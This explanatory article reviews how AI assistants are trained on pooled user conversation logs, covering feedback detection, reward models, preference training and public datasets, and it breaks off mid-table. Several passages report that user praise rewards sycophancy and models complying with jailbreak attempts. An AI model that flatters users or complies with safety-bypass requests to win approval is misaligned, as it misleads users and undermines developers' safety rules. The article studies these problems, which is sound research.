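# Learning from pooled user conversations with AI systems

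## What conversation logs contain and why they are pooled

Learning from pooled user conversations means training an AI assistant further on records of how people have used it, in order to improve it. The company that runs the assistant keeps an interaction log of each conversation, which contains what the user and the system wrote and anything the user clicked or edited. The company then combines, or pools, the logs of many users to train one model that they all share. The best-known case is ChatGPT, which, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

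Much of the appeal of conversation logs is their volume. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company ask how to get a training signal from the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through such models. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) says that answering users now takes more computing power than training does. Logs also record how the person who wanted the answer reacted to it, which books and web pages mostly don't.

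*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats a log as a list of triples: a request with its context, the assistant's answer, and the user's follow-up message. This message is the main source of implicit feedback, which is evidence about an answer that a researcher infers from what the user does next, such as complaining, rephrasing or keeping an edit. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a rating. Many conversations contain neither. In WildChat, a large public collection described below, only about 41% of conversations go beyond one exchange. In the rest, the user read the answer and left, and may or may not have been satisfied.

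### Chatting does not train the model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next token. Training adjusts the weights, but an ordinary chat doesn't change them. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes the model as a stateless function that takes in the whole conversation so far plus the new message at every turn, produces a reply, and keeps nothing. He quotes an Anthropic engineer who describes tens of thousands of identical servers all loading the same unchanging file. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that even telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

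Corrections and memory features make it look as if a model learns from its conversations. A model can act on a correction within a conversation because the correction is now part of its input, but the improvement goes away once the feedback is no longer there. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* aims to solve this problem. Memory features store short notes about a user and insert them into that user's later chats. The notes may help that person a good deal, but they do nothing for anyone else.

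### One conversation through the loop

In an invented example, a shop owner has a spreadsheet with months in column B and sale amounts in column C, and asks an assistant for a formula that gives the sales for March. The assistant offers =COUNTIF(B:B,"March"), which counts the rows marked March. The owner replies that this gives 42, the number of sales, but the question was about money. The assistant then offers =SUMIF(B:B,"March",C:C), which adds up the amounts in those rows, and the owner says thanks and leaves.

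The company's server logs these messages along with the version of the model that produced the answers. A filtering program then discards conversations from users who have opted out, strips names and e-mail addresses, and removes duplicates and traffic from automated scripts. A classifier, often another language model, labels the user's second message as a complaint about the first answer and counts the thanks in favour of the second. Engineers turn the labelled conversation into a training example and update the model's weights on it together with many thousands of others, so any single conversation changes the model very little. They run the new version through a fixed set of tests to check whether anything has got worse, and may also run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product. If the results are good, the new weights replace the old ones. The next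 person who asks for March's sales is then a little more likely to get SUMIF the first time, and the server logs that person's reaction too.

Cursor runs this loop on Composer, its coding model. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards, updates all the weights, runs the tests and deploys the new version. Jackson and colleagues report that a cycle takes about five hours. In 2024, Willison described models that stayed fixed for months or even years. The gap between a conversation and training can therefore be short or long, but in both cases training is a separate step, and people decide what goes into it.

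### From a log to a change in the weights

Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. All the methods below raise some of those probabilities and lower others. The introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers them in the order developers usually apply them.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce chosen example answers, token by token. For the shop owner's conversation, the trainer would put the SUMIF formula after the original request and raise the probability of each of its tokens in turn. This is simple and takes fairly little compute, but the example doesn't show what was wrong with COUNTIF.

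A preference pair does hold that information. It consists of two answers to one request, with one marked as better. Here SUMIF is the "chosen" answer and COUNTIF the "rejected" one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Pairs made from logs don't fit this format exactly, because the assistant wrote the second formula after reading the complaint, so the two answers responded to slightly different inputs. If the second one opened with an apology, it would make an odd reply to the original request.

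A reward model is a model that developers train to predict how good an answer is, or how a user will react to it. Its output is a single number. In the usual design, which goes by the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

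Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the preference pairs as well as possible. The trained model can then score answers that no user has seen.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Either way, the training signal is a measurable proxy for the quality people want, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

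It also matters which model wrote the answers in the log. On-policy data come from the model now in training, while off-policy data come from another model or an earlier version. Suppose the current model no longer answers the shop owner's question with COUNTIF but makes a new mistake. Lowering the probability of COUNTIF then has almost no effect, and the old log contains no complaint about the new mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" strictly, while people who work on preference data also include data from close relatives of the current model. Lambert thinks on-policy data are particularly important for this kind of training, though he concedes that there is little public documentation of the need. On-policy data are hard to collect from real users because developers have to release each new version to see how users react to it. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll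 out each version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collect the data for the next step.

### From the self-feeding chatbot to public collections

Chatbots were learning from their users' conversations before ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot", a small-talk program that gathered its own training examples. While it chatted, a second component estimated the user's satisfaction from their messages. If the estimate was above a threshold, the user's next line became an example for the bot to imitate. If it was below, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the reply became an example for a side task of predicting users' feedback. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on everything it had collected.

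They measured how often the bot picked the right reply out of twenty candidates. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind to 20,000 examples of people talking to each other raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. Adding them to the full 131,000 raised it from 44.7% to 46.3%, so the logs helped more when the bot had fewer human conversations to learn from. Feedback on mistakes was also more useful per example, since 20,000 feedback replies helped about as much as 60,000 lines from satisfied users.

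When Hancock and colleagues had the bot imitate its own earlier replies, using only those that seemed to have satisfied the user, its accuracy in the smaller setting fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Without that filter, it fell to 19.3%. Apparent user satisfaction was evidently a poor guide to which replies were worth imitating.

The users in this experiment were paid crowdworkers making small talk, where anything the person says is something the bot might say too. This isn't true of conversations with an assistant. For example, "That gives me the number of sales" is a useful complaint, but it doesn't answer a user's question. Hancock and colleagues recognized this limit and were confident only that the feedback half of their method would carry over.

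Studying assistants required logs of people using them, but the companies that had such logs mostly kept them private. Two academic groups therefore ran free chat services and published the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) paid for access to OpenAI's models and offered it free to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts.

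| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Internet addresses (rough count of users) | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, mostly the open model Vicuna | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| English share of turns | 78% | 53% |
| Average user message | about 70 tokens | about 296 tokens |

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are similar in size, but people used them for different things. Zheng and colleagues say that most LMSYS-Chat-1M users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions. Most of the questions were about coding and software. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 6.7% were about coding, while 61.9% were creative writing or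 help with writing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) judge that WildChat is closer to real needs, with longer interactions and more complex instructions, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M has more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

WildChat doesn't represent the general public either. Its users had found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and at least one of two automatic detectors flagged over 10% of their messages as toxic. Not all of the traffic is human conversation. A later, larger edition has huge spikes in daily conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of them. A result from either collection may not hold for a commercial assistant because the people and their requests differ, a problem called distribution shift.

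### What more data can and cannot fix

Developers pool conversations instead of training a separate model on each user's chats because one person produces too few reactions, and those reactions are noisy. People press the wrong button, complain because they are in a bad mood, or say thanks without checking the answer. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 conversations may never come up for a given user, but it will appear about a hundred times in a million logs. Jackson and colleagues report that their signal is noisy even with fresh on-policy data, and that they need large batches to see progress.

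The arithmetic behind this also shows where pooling stops helping. Suppose a developer wants to know q, the share of users who would approve of an answer on its merits. Each vote equals q, plus a systematic error b that pushes all votes the same way, plus random noise that averages zero and has variance σ². Averaging n independent votes leaves q and b as they were and shrinks the variance of the noise to σ²/n. The expected squared distance between the average and the truth is therefore

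mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

There is no n under the b².

Suppose votes have a standard deviation σ of 0.5, about right for yes-or-no votes that split fairly evenly, and a friendly tone inflates approval by 3 percentage points. The standard error, σ divided by the square root of the number of votes, n, measures how far chance alone typically moves the average.

| Votes | Standard error | Inflation from tone | Typical total error |
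|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | 5.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3 points | 3.04 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 3 points | 3.0004 points |

The two sources of error are equal at about 278 votes. Beyond that, most of the error is inflation, and going from ten thousand votes to a million barely reduces the total error.

It can even do harm when the votes decide between two answers. Say that a curt answer deserves 60% approval and a friendly, slightly worse one deserves 58%, which its tone lifts to 61%. With 100 votes each, the friendly answer comes out ahead about 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss. With a million votes each, it wins practically always. The extra data have turned an occasional wrong choice into a dependable one. (An inflation that affected both answers equally would cancel out. The trouble comes from errors that favour one kind of answer.)

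Real logs contain errors of this kind. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with harmful requests.

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent, and in logs they often are not. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one popular prompt for getting around a model's safety rules, all from just 211 users. Treating those as 3,903 separate opinions would badly overstate the evidence. Collecting more votes of the same sort does not solve this problem or the problem of tone. Both require better measurement, such as checking a sample of the answers for correctness or comparing answers that have the same tone.

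### Three different claims about the result

OpenAI's help page says that sharing conversations makes its models "more accurate and better at solving your specific problems" and improves their "general capabilities and safety". That sentence combines at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that a model trained on pooled conversations pleases its users more. This is the easiest claim to test, because users' reactions are both the training signal and the measure of success. In Cursor's A/B test of Composer, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, which is good evidence for it.

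The claim that the training corrects errors is stronger. Supporting it requires comparing answers with a standard that does not depend on users' preferences, such as a known solution or a program that runs. In the same A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. This measure is closer to such a standard because people tend to remove code that fails, but they also keep bugs they have not noticed.

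The third claim is that pooled conversations give a model new abilities. The shop owner's case would not support this claim, because the assistant produced SUMIF as soon as the owner explained the problem. It already had the ability, and training on the log would only bring it out sooner. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, in which training after the initial, large-scale stage brings out abilities the model already has. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions when its developers changed mainly this later training. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of a new ability. Success on tasks that the earlier model failed even with hints and many attempts would be better evidence. However, Lambert does not think later training only changes style, and he expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for lighter forms of such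 training.

The source of the better answers also matters. Zheng and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes, and the other on 45,000 conversations with stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first scored 45.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the second scored 47.7. The second set contained considerably more text, which may explain some of the difference. Still, users can only choose among the answers they are shown, and when a stronger model wrote those answers, much of any gain in ability may come from that model rather than from the users.

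## Finding feedback in ordinary conversation

When users haven't rated the assistant's answers, a developer has to judge the answers from the users' follow-up messages. There are too many messages for people to read, so a language model usually labels them. If its labels are wrong, training will favour answers that users didn't like.

### Five kinds of follow-up

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sort feedback into five categories, one positive and four negative. They count a message as feedback if part of it refers to the assistant's last answer. The examples below show how the shop owner from the previous section might have reacted to the COUNTIF formula. The last column gives the number of cases one of the researchers found by reading 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, all with at least one follow-up message.

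| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |
| Rephrasing | "How much money did I take in March?" | 37 |
| Error pointed out, with a correction | "No, that counts the sales. I wanted the total amount." | 18 |
| Error pointed out, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Is that the number of sales or the amount?" | 24 |

The negative categories are separate because they have different uses. A correction shows what to change, while "That's wrong" only marks an answer to avoid. A rephrased request can supply a preference pair because the assistant answers much the same question twice, but this assumes that the second answer is better. A request for clarification is doubtful as negative feedback, since the answer may have been mostly right even though it left out something the user wanted.

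To label conversations automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave each one to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with a prompt that described the five categories and gave a sample phrase for each. They instructed the model to copy every passage that contained feedback and name its category, or to write "No Feedback" if there was none. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages or whose category was not on the list.

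The list of categories was essential. When the researchers asked the model only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693, and none matched the feedback they had found by hand. Often the passage was the user's original request, made before there was any answer to react to. The researchers also asked the model to rate its confidence in each label so they could drop the doubtful ones, but it gave over 96% of the labels the top score.

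### Why the counts disagree

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in 77 of their 223 conversations, or 35%. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a newer open model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. The model labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations, labelled every user message after the first, and found feedback in well over half of those messages.

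| Count | Sample | Labelled by | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | a person | 35% of conversations |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 1,000 WildChat conversations | Mixtral-8x7B | 49% of conversations |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 WildChat follow-ups | gpt-oss-120b | 18% of messages |
| Liu and colleagues | 74 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations (one dropped) | people | 58% of second messages, 96% from the fifth on |
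| Liu and colleagues | 34 WildChat conversations | people | 88% of second messages, 99% from the fifth on |

Some of these figures are shares of conversations and others are shares of messages. If each follow-up had an independent 18% chance of containing feedback, a conversation with five follow-ups would have a 63% chance of containing some. An 18% share of messages can therefore correspond to a much higher share of conversations.

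This doesn't explain why Peng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues got different results, since both counted messages. Much of the difference probably comes from which conversations they used. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues reused the conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so the share with feedback was certain to be high. They drew the 34 WildChat conversations at random, but 29 of them had at least four user messages, whereas most WildChat conversations have only one. People who continue that long are often still trying to get what they asked for.

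The papers also define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of implicit feedback, because it implies that the first plot was unsatisfactory. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of their labelled messages by hand and found that about 14% of the neutral ones were related follow-up questions, while the rest were new requests. Counting all such follow-up questions as feedback would raise the total from 18% to about 29%, still far below 88%.

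When Peng and colleagues went on to build a training set, they counted related follow-up questions as a sign of positive engagement. Under the older scheme, many of the same messages would be labelled as requests for clarification, which count as negative. *WildFeedback* (2024) defines satisfaction even more broadly, to include users sharing more personal details or opinions. A developer who combined labels from these projects would train on contradictory data.

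Even people who share a set of guidelines don't always agree. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 on whether a message contains feedback, and Liu and colleagues report 0.70. On the exact category of feedback, Liu and colleagues report a lower kappa of 0.60.

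Of these counts, the one by Peng and colleagues gives the best rough idea of what a large log contains, because their sample is much larger and they didn't choose it for its feedback. All three groups found that praise is rare. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their detector on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, it found about 15 negative cases for every positive one. They don't find this surprising, because complaining may get the user a better answer, while saying thanks usually won't.

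### How accurate the detectors are

The Mixtral detector labelled 134 passages as feedback in the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had read. Only 58 of these were correct, a precision of 43%. The conversations contained 101 real cases, so its recall, the share of real feedback it found, was about 58%. When the detector also had to name the right category of feedback, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. The researchers thought many of the false alarms were debatable. In one, a user asked how the model worked and then whether they could build it on their own computer, and the detector labelled the second question a request for clarification.

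Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with worked examples and gave it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested this detector in two ways. The sparse test used only messages that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had marked as feedback, each with just the exchange before it. In the dense test, the detector labeled every user message after the first in a whole conversation, which is closer to what a developer needs.

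| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: feedback or none | 81.1% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy: praise, complaint or neither | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy: all six labels | 47.4% | 49.0% |
| Precision for any feedback | 100% | 61.1% |
| Recall for any feedback | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Precision for praise | 62.5% | 25.8% |
| Recall for praise | 55.6% | 32.0% |

The 100% precision means little, because every message in the sparse test contained feedback, so the label "feedback" could not be wrong. The dense results are poor. About two thirds of the messages in the first dense test contained feedback, so a program that always answered "feedback" would have scored 67%, compared with the detector's 41.6%.

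The scores in the dense column also seem inconsistent. Merging praise and complaints into a single class can't lower accuracy, yet the detector scored lower with two classes than with three, so the two scores can't describe the same labels on the same messages. The averages published for the three-class test are possible only if about three quarters of its messages were neutral. The dense figures are best read as rough evidence that the task is hard for a small model.

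Newer models may do better. Peng and colleagues checked gpt-oss-120b's labels by hand and found that most of its positive and negative labels were correct. They do not report recall.

### Why rare praise is hard to collect

Even a good detector produces mostly false positives when its target is rare enough. Suppose 1% of a million follow-up messages contain praise, and a detector labels 90% of those messages as praise, along with 2% of the rest. It correctly labels 9,000 of the 10,000 messages with praise and wrongly labels 19,800 of the other 990,000, so only 9,000 of its 28,800 labels, or 31%, are right.

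In general, if p is the share of messages that contain praise, r the recall and f the misfire rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

False alarms are much less of a problem for complaints. If complaints make up 17% of one million messages, a detector with the same r and f finds 153,000 of them and raises 16,600 false alarms, so 90% of its labels are right. Collecting ten million messages would leave both percentages unchanged.

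Making the detector stricter helps. If it caught only half of the praise but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the other messages, it would produce 5,000 true labels and 990 false ones, so 83% of its labels would be correct. A company with a large log can miss half of the praise and still have enough examples. However, a strict detector will mostly find the plainest cases, such as "thank you!!", and the people who write those may differ from other satisfied users in what they ask for and what they like.

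Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much their praise labels improved training. They trained Mistral-7B, a model not yet trained to chat, on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 78% of the time, compared with 75% when the model was trained on the same number of random conversations instead. Two other automatic judges showed larger gaps between praised and random training, of 4 and 6 points. The labels helped a little, but most of the improvement came from training on conversations of any kind.

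### What praise and complaints are evidence of

A label can correctly record a user's feedback even when the feedback is mistaken. Suppose the shop owner thanks the assistant for the SUMIF formula, but some rows have "Mar" in the month column instead of "March". The formula skips those rows without warning, so the total is too low. The thanks are good evidence that the answer looked right to the owner, but weaker evidence that it was right.

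Complaints have a similar weakness. "That's wrong" is good evidence that the user didn't get what they wanted, but the request may have been vague, or the user may be mistaken. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes students' messages to ChatGPT, including one from a student who thought the answer was wrong because of a friend's mark of 84 out of 100. Complaints are more useful when users explain what is wrong, as the shop owner did, because a developer can check them.

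Users sometimes complain about answers that the developer wants. Peng and colleagues found users objecting when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request, and they used a second labelling step to find and fix about 572 such cases. But refusals don't explain most complaints. Liu and colleagues estimate that refusals make up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and that they are about as common before praise as before complaints.

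Users may also respond badly to an honest "I don't know." *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with wrong, made-up ones, and least satisfied with refusals to answer.

#### The requests behind the praise

Liu and colleagues also looked at the requests that led to praise or complaints. They used their detector to collect 1,000 requests of each kind from both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and added 1,000 random requests from each dataset. They then scored the requests for toxicity with Perspective, an automatic tool, and for quality on seven criteria, such as specificity and complexity.

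In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and the user praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who treated that praise as a judgment of quality would be rewarding the model for complying with such requests.

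The results for quality differ between the collections:

| Average quality score | Random requests | Before a complaint | Before praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.311 | 0.231 | 0.181 |
| WildChat | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.331 |

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, praise followed the weakest requests, which were less specific and needed less knowledge. In WildChat, praised requests scored higher overall than random ones, but only because of one criterion, creativity, on which they scored 0.546 against 0.236. On the other six criteria together, they averaged 0.295, below the 0.327 of the random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildChat users were praising good answers to demanding requests, but praise may instead be more common after creative writing. If so, training a model on praised answers would expose it to a lot of stories and relatively few technical questions.

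All these groups depend on the detector, which makes many mistakes with praise. Some of the "praised" requests had received none. If those mistakes are fairly random, the real differences between the groups are larger than the measured ones.

#### Asking the users themselves

All the accuracy figures so far compare a detector with other people's reading of a message, and those people can't know how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the user messages that came right after such an answer, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

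The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across thresholds from strict to lenient. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it saw only the user's message. A much smaller model, BERT-small, scored 33% after training on part of the data, and no method did noticeably better.

GPT-5.1's score fell to about 20% when it was also shown the assistant's answer. In one case, the user had moved on to a different piece of code, and the model apparently misclassified the change of topic as annoyance. BERT-small scored 32% when given only the assistant's answer, so the user's follow-up message added almost nothing to its performance. Each test included fewer than fifty dissatisfied messages, so the differences between methods are uncertain. Still, much of the dissatisfaction users reported was hard to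 detect in what they wrote next.

### Users who leave without reacting

Many users write nothing after the AI responds. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out explicit and adversarial ones. It found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed.

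The most common pattern was the walkaway, Potts and Sudhof's term for a conversation that ends abruptly and without explanation. In another, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Users won't complain about mistakes of that kind, so a model trained on complaints will mostly learn about errors that users can spot.

The 79% needs some care because 63% of conversations in this sample contained only one user message, which left no room for a complaint. Among the longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The labels also come from a language model. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 94% of them, but both could make the same mistake, and a user who leaves may have got what they needed. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. These models failed much less often. Most of their failures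 were still invisible, but that is almost inevitable when there is no second message.

An older sample labelled by people also supports this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention 100 conversations with the 2019 self-feeding chatbot, in which annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of negative feedback.

A developer can conclude little from a user's silence. Suppose half of 200 answers are bad, and users complain about 21% of the bad ones, which is the visible and mixed share in WildChat, and 2% of the good ones. Of the 23 answers that draw complaints, 21 are bad, or 91%. Of the 177 that draw none, 79 are bad, or 45%, which is only slightly below the 50% among all answers. Treating every silent user as satisfied would therefore add those 79 bad answers to the good examples.

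Leaving out silent users causes a different problem, because the people who react are not a random sample. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, messages of frustration were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop using ChatGPT. The long conversations that contain so much feedback come from the people who stayed. To learn about the rest, a developer has to check a random sample of the answers that got no reply, or ask some of those users whether the answer worked.

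## Rewriting the answers that users complained about

Many complaints contain hints about how to improve the answer. Some researchers therefore have a language model rewrite the answer using the complaint, then train the assistant to give the rewritten answer the first time. Assistants trained this way have mostly improved on tests, but much of the improvement also appears when the rewriting model doesn't see the complaint.

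### From a complaint to a training example

The method starts with a follow-up message that a detector has labelled as a complaint, such as the shop owner's remark that COUNTIF counted the sales instead of adding up the money. A program gives a language model the original request, the failed answer and the complaint, and asks for a better answer. Here the model would probably write the SUMIF formula.

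The rewrite should read as a first reply, unlike the second answer already in the log. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tell the rewriting model not to mention the feedback, not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for more, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user wants otherwise.

The developer then drops the complaint and pairs the new answer with the original request, because the next shop owner won't have complained yet. The rewriting model had extra information, but the assistant has to learn to give the same answer from the request alone. This makes sense only if most people who make that request would want the same change. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.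 An assistant trained on that rewrite would learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone asking the same question. A person checked 165 of its classifications and found 86% correct.

The rewriting model also has to act on the complaint, which some models often fail to do. In *Seq@K* (2026), coding models received feedback on a failed attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of cases and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

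Once the rewrites exist, the developer can use supervised fine-tuning on them alone, or train on preference pairs with the rewrite as the chosen answer and the old answer as the rejected one. The usual method for pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, but computes each answer's score from the model in training:

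score = β × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy of it)

The developer chooses β, often 0.1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both scores are 0 and the formula gives the rewrite a 50% chance of being preferred. Training raises this chance. To reach 88% with β at 0.1, the two logarithms must differ by 20. This takes only a small change per token, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the rewrite about 5% more probable and each token of the old answer about 5% less probable.

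### WildFeedback and its GPT-4 rewrites

*WildFeedback* (2024) was an early attempt to do this on a large scale. Its researchers, most of them at Microsoft, had GPT-4o search 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one user message for signs of dissatisfaction, which it found in 13,582. GPT-4o then summarised what each user wanted, such as concise and direct answers, and wrote a new answer using that summary as an instruction. The researchers paired the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, which they labelled as rejected, producing 20,281 pairs.

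The researchers also made a version for each model they planned to train, in which that model wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Small models often ignored the summary. Only about half of their "preferred" answers, written with the summary, fitted the user's wishes better than the answers written without it, compared with over 70% for GPT-4o. The researchers therefore discarded the pairs in which the "preferred" answer was not the better fit.

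They trained three small chat models, first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on 20,000 requests from UltraFeedback, a collection drawn from existing instruction datasets. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each request and picked the better one, with no users involved. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

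| Model and test | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4o answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Phi 3, Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA 3, Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 32.9 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 2, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

All three models improved a lot with WildFeedback, but they improved nearly as much with UltraFeedback, which doesn't use user complaints. On AlpacaEval 2, Phi 3 and LLaMA 3 gained about 80% as much from UltraFeedback as from WildFeedback, and Qwen 2 gained slightly more from UltraFeedback. When the small models wrote their own answers, all three scored higher on both tests with WildFeedback than with UltraFeedback, by 1.3 to 6.9 points.

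Even that lead may not come from the complaints, because the two datasets contain different requests. WildFeedback's prompts include the earlier conversation and average 929 tokens, while UltraFeedback's average 159. To isolate the complaints' effect, a researcher has to keep the requests the same and remove only the complaints.

### A stronger model that never sees the complaint

When GPT-4o rewrites a weaker assistant's answer, the new answer may be better because of the complaint or because GPT-4o writes better answers anyway. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges with complaints from each of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and had GPT-4o-mini answer each request in two ways. They gave it the request, the old answer and the complaint for the "complaint" rewrite, and only the request for the "from scratch" answer.

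An open reward model then scored the answers twice, once with the user's complaint and once with only the original request. The table shows how often the first answer in each comparison scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint in view | LMSYS, request only | WildChat, complaint in view | WildChat, request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against the old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
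| Complaint rewrite against the old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Complaint rewrite against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| The old assistant's second answer against its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers beat the original answers at least 81% of the time, even though the model hadn't seen the users' complaints. Rewrites that used the complaint were not clearly better than these fresh answers, even when the reward model also saw the complaint. When the reward model saw only the request, the rewrites lost badly to the fresh answers. This last comparison matters most for training, because the assistant will also see only the request.

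#### Training on the two kinds of answer

Liu and colleagues then used the answers for supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. Each training set had 20,000 conversations, and they repeated each run five times. They added a third set in which GPT-4o-mini answered random requests from scratch, to see whether requests that had led to complaints were especially useful.

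They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 real users' requests from WildBench, which are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers. Higher is better on both tests, and WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
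| LMSYS: praise and complaint labels only | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
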